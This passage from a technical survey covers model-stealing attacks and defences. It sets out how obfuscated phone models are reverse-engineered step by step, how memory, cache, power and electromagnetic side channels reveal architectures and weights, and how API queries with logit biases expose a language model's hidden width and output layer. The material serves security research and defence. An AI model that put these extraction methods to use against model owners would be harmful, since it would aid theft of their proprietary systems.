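Xu and colleagues argue that the thief gets little else, because a shallow network learns new tasks poorly. They tested this by retraining the originals and the imitations on CIFAR-100 and on STL10, an image dataset with ten classes and only 500 labelled training images per class.

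| Network | CIFAR-100, original / imitation (%) | STL10, original / imitation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 66.50 / 63.59 | 79.15 / 77.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.92 / 64.77 | 78.86 / 75.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.16 / 62.91 | 78.45 / 76.90 |

The imitations lose between 1.2 and 4.3 points, which is a weak deterrent. In the same paper, a GoogLeNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 reached only 58.49%, and a ResNet trained from scratch on STL10 reached 58.67%. A thief who starts from the imitation of ResNet therefore does about 17 points better on STL10 than someone who trains from scratch, and only about three points worse than someone who starts from the original.

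The thief could also train a deeper network to imitate the shallow one. Xu and colleagues say this would be difficult because the thief must know a powerful design and have good data. Knowing a powerful design is hardly an obstacle when designs like ResNet are public. Xu and colleagues also accept that an already compact network may be impossible to imitate without extra overhead, and they tested their method only on small images. Five layers would probably not be enough to imitate a modern language model.

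### Renaming layers and moving weights into code

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, kept the original network and disguised its file. They worked with TFLite, Google's widely used format for models on phones. A TFLite file lists the network's operations, how they connect, and the weights. An app also contains the TFLite library, which reads each operation's name in the file and runs the function with that name. The library is open source, so an owner can change the file and the library together. The tool makes five changes:

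- It gives every layer its own random name, such as "Tozwyu" for a convolution, and adds a copy of the convolution code to the library under that name. In the ten test models, 510 layers had shared 50 type names, and afterwards each had a unique one.
- It takes the weights out of the model file and writes them into the compiled code of the layer that uses them.
- It replaces the layer sizes in the file with false ones, either random or all equal to the largest. The modified library ignores them.
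- It adds false shortcuts, which are connections that the file lists and the library skips.
- It adds false layers, whose output the library never uses.

The obfuscated models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. They took about 1% longer to run and needed about 20% more memory. The main drawback is extra storage, because every renamed layer needs its own code. The library grew by between 8.7 and 126 MB. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but total storage still rose by between 3 and 60 MB per model.

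Zhou and colleagues then tried five existing tools. Three programs that convert TFLite models to other formats each converted at least nine of the ten unprotected models, and a fourth tool could read the weights and structure of all ten. The fifth, Smart App Attack, searches online for a public model that resembles the one in the app, and found a match for eight. After obfuscation, all five tools failed on every model.

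This result should be interpreted cautiously, because renaming the layers alone stopped the converters and the file reader. They presumably failed because they didn't recognize the new names, as would happen with any new kind of layer. A person who opens the library can look up what "Tozwyu" does. Zhou and colleagues expect this to take a lot of manual work, and recommend obfuscating the library's code as well.

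They also measured how similar each model's visible structure was to the original after obfuscation, on a scale where 1 means identical. With 30 false shortcuts and 30 false layers, the average similarity was 0.67, but for MiDaS, the largest model, it was still 0.92. Two of the ten models came from real apps, one for recognising fruit and the other for diagnosing skin cancer. Before obfuscation, their structures scored 0.98 and 0.99 against MobileNet, a public design, so the apps' owners apparently had weights to protect but no architecture of their own.

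### Watching the library work

About a year later, the same group showed how to undo its own tool. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, start from the fact that the model file must contain every layer's name, however meaningless, because the library uses the name to find the code. An attacker can use it in the same way. Their attack program, DLModelExplorer, works with Pin, a tool that inserts extra instructions into a running program:

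1. Run the model on made-up inputs and note which function the library calls for each random name.
2. Inside each function, find the step that loads the weights into memory. This step is the same in every layer, and its name is in TFLite's public source code. Copy the weights there.
3. Make each layer in turn simply copy its input to its output. If the answer doesn't change, the layer is false.
4. Work out what each remaining layer does. A convolution and a fully connected layer produce outputs of different shapes from the same input. For layers without weights, such as a ReLU, try the standard operations on the recorded input until one gives the recorded output.

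DLModelExplorer extracted 98.76% of the weights, told false layers from real ones with 99.89% accuracy and identified 98.39% of the operations. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model, and a network with n layers needed at most 2n runs. Getting past the false sizes and shortcuts requires no special attack, because TFLite has an official function that reports the true sizes during a run, and an attacker can delete each shortcut in turn to see whether the model still works.

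The attack succeeds because ModelObfuscator, like file encryption, hides the weights only until the library uses them.

### Coupling one layer to another

DynaMO, the defence in the same paper, keeps some weights disguised while the model runs. It multiplies one layer's weights and bias by a secret number a and divides a later layer's weights by a, so the two changes cancel.

Take the unit from the earlier examples, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, which turns inputs of 2 and 0.5 into 0.7. Suppose the next layer multiplies this by 3 and gets 2.1. With a = 0.4, the unit's weights become 0.2 and −0.4 and its bias becomes 0.08, so it computes

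0.4 − 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28.

The next layer's weight becomes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5, and 0.28 × 7.5 is again 2.1. The library runs no separate correction step for an attacker to find. The second layer can also come several steps after the first, and the tool picks the pairs at random.

Many phone networks use a capped ReLU, which turns any value above 6 into 6, and the cap interferes with the scaling. For example, a value of 8 should become 6, but scaling it by 0.4 gives 3.2, which is under the cap, and dividing by 0.4 then gives 8 again. DynaMO therefore adds an extra layer after the ReLU that divides by a and applies the cap a second time. These extra layers now affect the network's output, so step 3 of the attack no longer exposes them. DLModelExplorer recognised only 0.5% of them as additions.

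Against DynaMO, the share of weights the attack recovered fell to 52.52%, and the similarity between the recovered structure and the original fell from 0.98 to 0.58. Zhou and colleagues measured about 4% extra running time on a workstation and 1% on a phone. Memory use rose from 58.4 to 74.8 MB, slightly above ModelObfuscator's. The outputs differed from the original model's by about one part in ten million.

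The drop from 98.76% to 52.52% is probably weaker evidence of security than it seems. The test counts a weight as recovered only if it is within 0.0001 of the owner's original number. In the example, a thief who copies 0.2, −0.4, 0.08 and 7.5 has recovered nothing by this standard, but has a network that gives the same answers as the owner's. Structural similarity falls largely because the attack program misidentifies DynaMO's extra layers as original ones, and if the thief keeps those layers, the copy still works. Zhou and colleagues did not report how accurate a rebuilt model would be, which is what matters to an owner.

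The extra layers should also be easy to spot. Each one multiplies every value by the same constant, which a trained layer practically never does. A thief who finds a layer that multiplies everything by 2.5 can move that factor into a neighbouring layer and delete the extra layer.

### Leaving part of the correction with the user

ModelObfuscator and DynaMO run for anyone who has the app. KeyObf, the scheme in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, adds a key to DynaMO's coupled layers. It scales one layer by a number α, and a later layer has to multiply by 1/α to undo this. The owner splits the correction into two factors:

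1/α = r_model × r_key

The correction is the product of two factors, and the model contains only the first, not r_key. With α = 0.4, the correction is 2.5, so if r_key is 25, the model contains 0.1. The unit's scaled output of 0.28 then becomes 0.028 without the key and 0.7 with it. Each output channel of a layer can have its own key factor, but all channels share the same α.

Each customer gets a personal key and a credential, a small file that contains the key factors encrypted with AES under that key. The app decrypts the factors before the model runs. The owner can add a customer by issuing a new credential, without changing the model. KeyObf also disguises the model with ModelObfuscator's random names, false sizes and false connections.

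With the right key, six image classifiers kept their accuracy on CIFAR-100 almost exactly, 71.38% on average against 71.39% before. The three converters that had failed on ModelObfuscator failed here too, because they didn't recognise the layer names. Reading the file directly also failed, because the disguise had disrupted the layout of its fields. The researchers also ran the older tools on the same six classifiers, and their timings differ strikingly from those in the original papers:

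| Tool | Extra running time in its own paper | Extra running time in KeyObf's tests | Weights extracted in KeyObf's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelObfuscator | about 1% | 61% | 97.76% |
| DynaMO | 1–4% | 86% | 51.6% |
| KeyObf | 88% | 88% | 48.9% |

Part of the gap may come from the choice of models. Four of the six are small ResNets with many short layers, and KeyObf more than doubled their running time. The key itself added only 0.33%. Owners should measure the slowdown on their own models rather than rely on the published 1%.

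The library checks for a credential, but KeyObf's designers assume that a thief can remove this check and must then find the missing factors. They tested this attack on a ResNet-56 with ten coupled layers, using 100 labelled images, 2,000 attempts, and an automatic search that adjusts its guesses according to the error. They counted a search as successful if the network regained 90% of its original accuracy.

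| Key factors to find | Successful searches | Average accuracy afterwards (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (one per coupled layer) | 3 of 3 | 68.2 |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9 |
| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6 |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2 |
| 352 (one per channel) | 0 of 3 | 1.9 |

One factor per layer is clearly too few. The larger numbers may be less safe than they look, because the search treats the network as a black box and uses only its overall error. A thief who has rebuilt the network with DLModelExplorer's method could calculate which way to adjust each factor and train all 352 at once, as in the attack that trains only the signs of HPNN's neurons. With the network frozen, 352 is a very small number of unknowns to fit with 100 pictures. The factors needn't be exact either, since the network kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all of them were off by 3%.

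A licensed customer can get the factors without searching for them, because the app decrypts them into memory on the customer's own device, where a tool like Pin can copy them. Every customer's credential contains the same factors, so one customer who does this can unlock every copy. The KeyObf paper leaves revocation to future work.

### Misleading someone who measures the device

Some attackers never get the file. They may rent time on the same cloud GPU as the model, or have access to the device it runs on, and measure how long each operation takes and how much memory it reads and writes. From this trace they can infer the sequence of layers. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, built a tool that changes the trace but not the answers. It can alter a network in eight ways, and half of them change how many layers an observer counts:

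- Branching splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and joins their results.
- Deepening adds a layer that multiplies by the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
- Skipping adds a layer of zeros and adds its output to the real one.
- Selective fusion stops the compiler from merging a layer with the small operations that follow it.

The other four change how large a layer seems to be. Widening duplicates some of a layer's outputs and halves the weights applied to them. If the unit in the running example appears twice, the next layer receives 0.7 twice, multiplies each by 1.5 and still gets a total of 2.1. The tool can also pad a layer's filters with zeros, add zeros to its output, or change how the compiler divides the work.

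Using all of these on every layer would be slow. Adding a layer of zeros, for example, increases the time for a single convolution by 70% to 130%. The owner therefore sets a time budget, and a genetic algorithm looks for the best combination within it. The algorithm starts with 16 random combinations, runs each one on the actual GPU, and scores it by how badly a simulated attacker misreads the trace. It then keeps and mixes the best ones, repeating the process for about 20 generations.

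The score is the layer error rate, the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the attacker's guess into the true sequence, divided by the true number of layers. The simulated attacker is a neural network trained on thousands of random networks and their traces. With complete data on time, memory and cache, it identified the layer sequences of unobfuscated networks almost perfectly, with an error rate of 0.013 at most. After obfuscation, its guess for a ResNet-18 was wrong by 44 layers, an error rate of 2.44, and the network took only 2% longer to run. In another test, a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93.

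*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) found that NeurObfuscator's alterations follow predictable patterns, and anyone with a copy of the tool can generate as many examples of them as they like. Ahmadi and colleagues obfuscated random networks with the tool, then trained a translation model of the kind used between human languages to recover the original sequence of layers from the disguised one. This cut the error rate from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 new random networks, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard networks. They also rebuilt a VGG-11 classifier from the recovered design and trained it to within 1.4% of the original's accuracy.

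This attacker knows the method but not the random choices, as Kerckhoffs' principle recommends for a fair test. ReDLock, from the same paper, makes those choices less predictable. It uses a coin toss to decide whether to apply each alteration at each layer, makes 20 versions of the network this way, and keeps the one that the simulated attacker misreads most. NeuroUnlock's error rate against ReDLock was about 0.6, but Ahmadi and colleagues consider an error rate safe only when it is close to or above 1. The protected networks also took twice as long to run.

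In their next paper, *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) point out that the attack works because each type of layer has its own pattern of time and memory use. They use the same kinds of alterations as before, but search for the combination that makes the traces of all the layers most alike. The search isn't tuned against a particular attack, so the defense is less likely to work against only one. NeuroUnlock's error rate against DNN-Alias was 1.1, and the protected networks took about 1.4 times as long to run.

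### Disguises that are worth stealing

A high error rate shows that the attacker has the wrong design, but that design may be just as useful as the original. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) give an extreme example in *ObfuNAS*. They took a network that reaches 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and disguised its structure to look as different as possible. An attacker who copied and trained the disguised version would have reached 93.02%. The original was a poor design with a lot of room for improvement, but the example shows that maximising structural difference is the wrong goal.

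ObfuNAS instead searches for disguised architectures that are hard to train. Each candidate gives the same outputs as the original when the owner sets the weights, but has extra layers, wider layers or additional connections that should make training from scratch harder. An automatic search picks the candidate with the lowest accuracy after training, within a limit on extra computation. Zhou, Ren and Xu assume a strong attacker, who recovers the disguised architecture perfectly and trains it as well as the owner could. This attacker's model was at most 2.6% less accurate than the owner's, with a disguise that added 14% more computation.

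That is a fairer measure than the layer error rate, and the result is modest. A competitor who could get within 2.6% of a good model by copying the obfuscated architecture might accept the difference. The competitor could also train a well-known public design, which is the baseline for judging architecture protection, just as queries and public models are the baseline for judging weight protection.

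### Simplifying the network afterwards

All the disguises except the shallow imitation have to preserve the original computation, and someone who can watch the program run can use this against them. DLModelExplorer already collects the weights, the operations and the order in which they run. The result may have too many layers and strange scales, but a thief can simplify it:

| What the thief finds | What to do with it |
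| --- | --- |
| A layer whose output the library never uses | delete it |
| A layer of zeros added to another layer's output | delete it |
| A layer that multiplies everything by one constant | move the constant into a neighbouring layer |
| Two layers that read the same input and join their outputs | merge them into one |
| Two identical outputs | keep one and add up the weights that read them |

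None of these steps requires the owner's original weights. The compiler that NeurObfuscator relies on already precomputes constants and merges repeated expressions to save time, and a thief could add rules like the ones in the table. NeurObfuscator and DNN-Alias assume attackers who see only timings and memory traffic, so they were not meant to stop this thief. DynaMO was meant to stop this thief, and a test that simplifies its networks and then compares accuracy and structure would be much more informative than the share of exact weights.

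A thief still couldn't tell whether the owner designed two parallel layers or a tool split one in half, or what a layer's scale was before DynaMO changed it. This hardly matters, since the alternatives give the same outputs.

Moving the corrections into a TEE, as the weight disguises do, would hide KeyObf's factors from a customer using Pin, but not the architecture. An owner with an unusual layer could run that whole layer inside the TEE, if it is small enough, and leave the standard layers outside. An observer would then see the data entering and leaving the TEE, its size and the time in between, but not the operation.

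## Recovering a hidden architecture from side channels and outputs

A network's architecture can leak even when every weight is encrypted in memory. Memory encryption scrambles the data at each address, but the processor still sends out the addresses in the order in which the network computes. Someone who watches the memory bus can therefore count and time the numbers that each layer reads and writes. Memory traffic is a side channel, as are a chip's power draw, temperature and radio emissions. NeurObfuscator and DNN-Alias are designed to mislead people who take such measurements.

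### Working out a layer from its memory traffic

*Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, gives the equations for an attack that Hua, Zhang and Suh published in 2018. The attacker is a customer who runs the network on their own machine. The attacker sees the address and time of every memory access, but nothing inside the processor.

The attacker first finds where each layer ends. A layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so a new layer begins when the processor first reads an address it has just written. The attacker then counts how many inputs and weights each layer read and how many outputs it wrote.

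Suppose the first layer of an image classifier reads a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 numbers), reads 1,728 weights and writes 16,384 numbers. If it is a convolution with square filters of width f, d output channels and an output of width w, then

f² × 3 × d = 1,728, so f² × d = 576

w² × d = 16,384

Filters of width 1 would need 576 channels, but 16,384 doesn't divide by 576. Widths of 2, 4 and 8 fail in the same way. A width of 12 would need 4 channels and an output 64 pixels wide, twice as wide as the picture, which this kind of layer can't produce. Only widths of 3 and 6 remain. Leaving aside unusual forms of pooling (merging neighbouring outputs), three designs fit:

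| Filters | Channels | Output width | Steps | Multiplications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 64 | 16 | filter moves two pixels at a time | 442,368 |
| 3 × 3 | 64 | 16 | filter moves one pixel at a time, then 2 × 2 pooling | 1,769,472 |
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 32 | filter moves one pixel at a time | 1,769,472 |

The first design needs a quarter of the arithmetic of the others, so the layer's running time would probably identify it. The next layer helps to separate the other two, because its weights have to match either 64 input channels or 16. The attacker trains the remaining designs and keeps the most accurate. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated traces of four small networks with four to eight layers, and were left with between one and eight complete designs for each. The attacker can't identify the activation function this way, because a ReLU changes the values but not how many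 there are.

Counting is harder on real chips because they keep some data on the chip and reuse it. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) notes that different layer shapes can then produce the same traffic, and proposes using the chip's known reuse pattern to narrow down the candidates.

### Traces from protected processors

Attackers can get fine-grained address traces even from current confidential hardware. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on Intel's confidential virtual machines. The attacker controls the host computer and combines Intel's memory-management functions with a cache side channel to see which 64-byte blocks of memory the protected machine accesses. TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts with over 90% similarity by watching lookups in the table that turns text into tokens, although all the machine's memory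 stayed encrypted. It did not target architectures, but a much coarser trace is enough to count a layer's weights. The attack would reveal less about a model on a data-centre GPU, which keeps the weights in memory inside its own package, out of the host's view.

Access patterns can also reveal parameters if the program's behaviour depends on the numbers it processes. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a small network inside SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program. The attacker is assumed to control the operating system and to know the architecture already, and can run the protected program one instruction at a time and see which memory pages it touches.

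Many activation functions use the exponential function, whose code follows different paths for small and large inputs. In Intel's library for SGX, the path changes at about 0.35 and 88.72, among other points. Suppose the unit from the earlier examples, with a first weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.2, applies the exponential to its sum. An attacker who holds the second input at 0 and raises the first sees the path change when the first input reaches 0.30 and 177.04. Between these points the sum rose by 88.37 and the input by 176.74, so the weight is 88.37 / 176.74 = 0.5. The bias is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.2.

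Spielman and colleagues recovered every weight and bias in the first layer of a network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight. They recovered only some of the parameters in deeper layers, and only under particular conditions. The owner can prevent this by using mathematical functions that run the same instructions for every input, as good cryptographic libraries do, but the layer sizes would remain as visible as before.

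Another user of a shared server can learn much less. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a program on one GPU to monitor a model running on another GPU in the same machine. The program timed its own reads of the host's memory, which slowed down when the other GPU was using many different memory pages. Estimates of the length of the model's answers based on these timings had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, but the paper did not recover any architecture. The signal stops growing at about 24 MiB, which is less than one large layer of a language model, so it would be a poor way to measure layers. The signal also disappeared when the model ran on a production serving system that moves data in short bursts.

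The older experiments did recover architectures, though under favorable conditions. Hua and co-authors reconstructed the image classifiers AlexNet and SqueezeNet, but *CSI Neural Network* (2018) points out that they took their measurements through a hardware Trojan, a spying circuit they had added to the chip. According to *I Know What You See* (2018), they could also recover weights if the chip skipped zeros to save time. Skipping zeros makes the number of writes depend on the results. In the example above, with a ReLU in place of the exponential, the unit's output disappears from the traffic when the first input falls to −0.4, which gives the ratio of the bias to the weight. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that memory traces reveal the architecture trivially, but reveal the weights only on chips with such data-dependent shortcuts.

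Traffic between a processor and its GPU once revealed even more. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that the Hermes Attack recorded this traffic and produced a copy of a model with identical architecture and parameters. Nvidia's confidential mode now encrypts the link, which hides the parameters, but someone who records the traffic can still see when data cross and how much.

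Attackers who share a processor with the victim can also use the processor's cache, a small fast memory. In an attack called Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a piece of a shared mathematical library from the cache, waits, and times how long reading it again takes. A fast read means the victim has used that piece in the meantime. Neural network software calls the same matrix routines for almost every layer and feeds them blocks of fixed size, so the number of calls gives the approximate size of each matrix.

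In their survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) write that DeepCache and Cache Telepathy reconstructed convolutional networks on CPUs in this way and recovered parameters as well. Spielman and colleagues, however, credit Cache Telepathy only with recovering design details such as the number of layers and the activation functions, and say that most such work does not recover exact weights. Their account seems more likely, because a matrix routine runs the same instructions whatever the weights are.

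### Power, heat and radio emissions

Any user of an Nvidia GPU can normally read its power draw and temperature with a standard command. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded both readings seven times a second for two minutes while transformers ran on an A40, a data-centre GPU. Larger models draw more power and heat the chip faster. On a smaller GPU, the power also rose in steps as a translation model generated each word, because each new word lengthened the text it had to process. The sensors measure the whole chip, so a customer with one slice of a GPU could use them to monitor a model in another slice.

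Chaudhuri and colleagues collected 100 recordings of each model and trained a small network to classify them:

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Number of attention heads, nine custom transformers | 100 |
| Number of layers, given the number of heads | 96–100 |
| Developer family, eight public language models | 89 on average |
| Developer family, eight public vision models | 85 on average |

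The classifier still identified families of language models with about 89% accuracy when other programs ran on the same GPU. However, it can only choose among models it was trained on. A thief could use it to learn which public design an owner started from, but it would label an entirely new design as the most similar of those models. Nvidia responded that operators should turn these readings off for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing or GPUs divided between customers.

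Electromagnetic measurements can recover a network's weights, at least for tiny networks. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. They fed known inputs to a network with two convolutional layers and tried every possible value for each weight, of which an 8-bit weight has only 256. For each guess, they calculated how many bits in the chip's registers would flip. Each flip uses a little energy, so the flips calculated from the correct guess best match the recorded signal.

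The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer, using 100,000 to 300,000 recordings for a typical weight. BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on the same kind of device, needed millions. Combining measurements from several moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number of recordings needed for one weight to about 10,000. The attackers already knew the architecture, and they set some inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 24 million times as many weights, although a thief who wanted only a small private adapter on a public model would need to recover far fewer.

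Horvath and colleagues also placed an antenna near an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Without opening the card, they detected a signal that depended on the weights, and they still found some leakage from one metre away, through glass. They call this part exploratory. *Guess My Weight* (2026) uses power measurements to recover only a single 32-bit weight.

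*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) uses timing and electromagnetic signals to tell convolutional architectures apart. This is easier than reading weights, since whole layers affect the recorded signals much more than single weights do. However, in a review of attacks on neural network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of the research was on simple processors that do one operation at a time, whereas commercial AI chips do thousands at once.

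### What a language model's answers reveal

A customer who only sends queries has no bus or antenna to watch, but can still learn about the model's design from its answers. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit. The number h, the model's hidden dimension or width, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

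Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of just h columns. Suppose that h is 2, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the columns of W are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Three prompts that lead to internal values of (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1) give these logits:

(3, 1, 7, 2), (1, 2, 4, −1) and (2, −1, 3, 3)

The third list is the first minus the second. The customer will find only two independent lists however many prompts they send, so they know that h is 2 without seeing W. In practice, rounding makes these relationships inexact, so the customer calculates the singular values of the collected lists, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop.

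Two groups used this method on commercial models in early 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before testing its models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's score. By pushing four new tokens at a time into the top five, they could collect scores for every token.

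| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The attack also recovered the parameters in W for the first two models, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. W is a small part of each model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated a width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000.

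OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a probability only for the token the model wrote, and no longer accept biases.

Ellis and colleagues showed that this is still enough for a rough estimate of the model's width. Their method, NightVision, sends thousands of odd prompts, such as strings of symbols from many scripts, which make the model's next token very unpredictable. It repeats each prompt up to a million times, until the same few thousand tokens have turned up for most of the prompts. It then puts the probabilities of those tokens in a table and estimates the width from the table's singular values.

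NightVision then estimates the number of layers L from the time the model takes to start answering a long prompt. For a prompt of ℓ tokens, this time is roughly

T = β × L × ℓ² × h + α

NightVision estimates α and β from open models, measures T for several prompt lengths and solves for L, the number of layers. The width and the number of layers then give an approximate parameter count.

On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total parameters were within about 53% on average. With an error that large, a 100-billion-parameter model could be estimated at 47 to 153 billion. The attack also needs roughly 400 billion tokens for a typical model, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The timing part needs only 10 million tokens, but Ellis and colleagues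 calibrated it on servers they controlled. Commercial providers run different chips and may process many customers' requests together. A competitor would probably learn more from a model's price and speed than from this attack.

A service that withholds all probabilities can still leak its logits if it accepts biases. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that they could find the logits by raising one token's bias until the model chose it, though this took more queries. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a pair of logits exactly, in at most 52 queries, using only the tokens that the model chose. They exploited the fact that computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, which makes the result of adding a bias depend slightly on the size of the logit. They extracted the whole output layer of a small model, again apart from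 an unknown mixing. A provider can stop the rounding leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

The width is also easy to disguise. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an open model with a width of 768, and multiplied them by small random numbers at every step. Measurements of the width then gave 1,024, and the model's predictions hardly changed.

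### Why encrypted inference publishes the graph

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation hide the weights, but the standard protocols reveal the computation graph, which consists of the operations and the connections between them. A computer doing arithmetic on encrypted numbers can't read them to decide what to do next, so it needs instructions that specify in advance which numbers to add and which to multiply. Anyone who reads those instructions can see the number of layers and the width of each. In multi-party computation, all the computers have to carry out the same step together. A matrix product and a ReLU require different messages, and the messages get longer as the layer gets larger.

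*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* raises this objection to both methods. Liu and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption doesn't hide memory addresses either.

How much of the architecture is exposed depends on who runs the computation. If the owner's server runs the network on a customer's encrypted input, the customer never receives the instructions. But the customer often has to choose encryption settings that support the number of successive multiplications the network performs, which gives a rough idea of its depth. If the customer's own machine runs an encrypted model, the customer has the whole computation graph.

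### What it costs to hide the design

The simplest defence is padding. The chip could round every count up to the next power of two, so in the worked example it would read 2,048 numbers instead of 1,728. This adds 19% to the reading for this layer and never more than doubles it for any layer. An observer would then know only that the layer has between 1,025 and 2,048 weights, so with 3 × 3 filters it could have any number of channels from 38 to 75. The order of the layers would still be visible.

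Liu and colleagues instead hide the boundaries between layers. Just before each boundary, the processor secretly rearranges some of the data it is about to use, so the observer can't tell when the processor first reads a number written by the previous layer. The processor also makes dummy reads and writes so that all the rearranged addresses appear to be accessed equally often. Beforehand, it scatters the whole model across memory in a random order. The four test networks needed 4.5% more memory accesses on average with 64 rearranged addresses per boundary, and 39% more with 512.

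The number of designs that fitted the trace grew by many orders of magnitude, and the overhead did not increase with depth. But the test used simulated traces and small networks. An attacker who expects an ordinary design, with 3 × 3 filters and channel numbers such as 64 or 128, could immediately discard most of those candidates. The attacker could also still use power and timing measurements.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) gives a much stronger guarantee. It continually moves data around, so the addresses an observer sees are unrelated to the data the program wants. Hiding one access takes on the order of log N real accesses, where N is the number of addresses. For a model with 7 billion weights, each at its own address, log₂ N is about 33. A language model reads every weight for each token it writes, and memory speed already limits most models, so ORAM might make it dozens of times slower. Storing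 the weights in larger blocks would reduce the slowdown somewhat. ORAM also doesn't hide how many accesses the program makes or when it pauses, so the owner would have to add padding.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is better suited to small tables. *OTRO* proposes square-root ORAM to protect the tokenizer's table from attacks like TDXRay. In the classic version, the program adds 100 dummy entries to a table of 10,000, shuffles them all into a secret random order and keeps a buffer with room for 100 entries. Each lookup reads the whole buffer and then one table entry, either the one it needs or, if that is already in the buffer, a dummy. After 100 lookups, the program reshuffles everything. This takes a few hundred reads per lookup, which is little for a tokenizer that looks up each piece of text once, but far too much for a model that reads billions of weights per token.

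Hiding the graph from the computer that executes it requires another method. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* lists architecture-hiding inference among the recent extensions of multi-party computation, but describes multi-party computation as unsuitable for models on customers' devices because it needs so much communication.

One general way to hide a design is to run every candidate and select the right result in secret. The three designs in the worked example all write 16,384 numbers, so the owner can supply three encrypted selectors a, b and c, one equal to 1 and the others to 0, and have the computer calculate

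output = a × Y₁ + b × Y₂ + c × Y₃

where Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the three designs' results. The computer can't tell which result survives. But it has to do 3,981,312 multiplications plus another 49,152 for the selection, about nine times as many as the first design needs alone, and all of them encrypted. Ten such layers would leave an observer with 59,049 possible networks. The observer would still know all the options for each layer, and the largest size the network could have.

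## What a thief gains from one asset without the other

An attacker who observes encrypted inference learns a network's architecture but none of its weights, whereas one who deobfuscates the weights of a model on a phone usually gets the architecture too.

### Training a stolen design

A thief who has only the architecture is in the owner's position just before training began, but without the owner's data. For a small image model, the missing computing power costs almost nothing. In the DeepObfuscation experiments, a ResNet-18 took 10.5 microseconds to classify one CIFAR-10 picture. Training on a picture takes roughly three times as long, because the software runs the network forwards, works backwards through it and adjusts the weights. Two hundred passes through the 50,000 training pictures would therefore take

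200 × 50,000 × 3 × 10.5 µs = 315 seconds.

Loading data makes real runs slower, but even ten times this figure is less than an hour, which costs a few dollars on a rented GPU. The data matter much more, because a hospital's labelled X-rays, unlike CIFAR-10, are not available for anyone to download.

The computing bill is much larger for a language model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, quoted $5.6 million for training its V3 model, a figure that covers only the final training run. It also published V3's design, so anyone can have what an architecture thief would get, but they would still have to pay for training. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, three US security agencies, described the figure as misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek took from other companies' models. Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4,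 which dates from 2023. The strongest models of 2026 presumably cost more.

### Whether a new design is worth stealing

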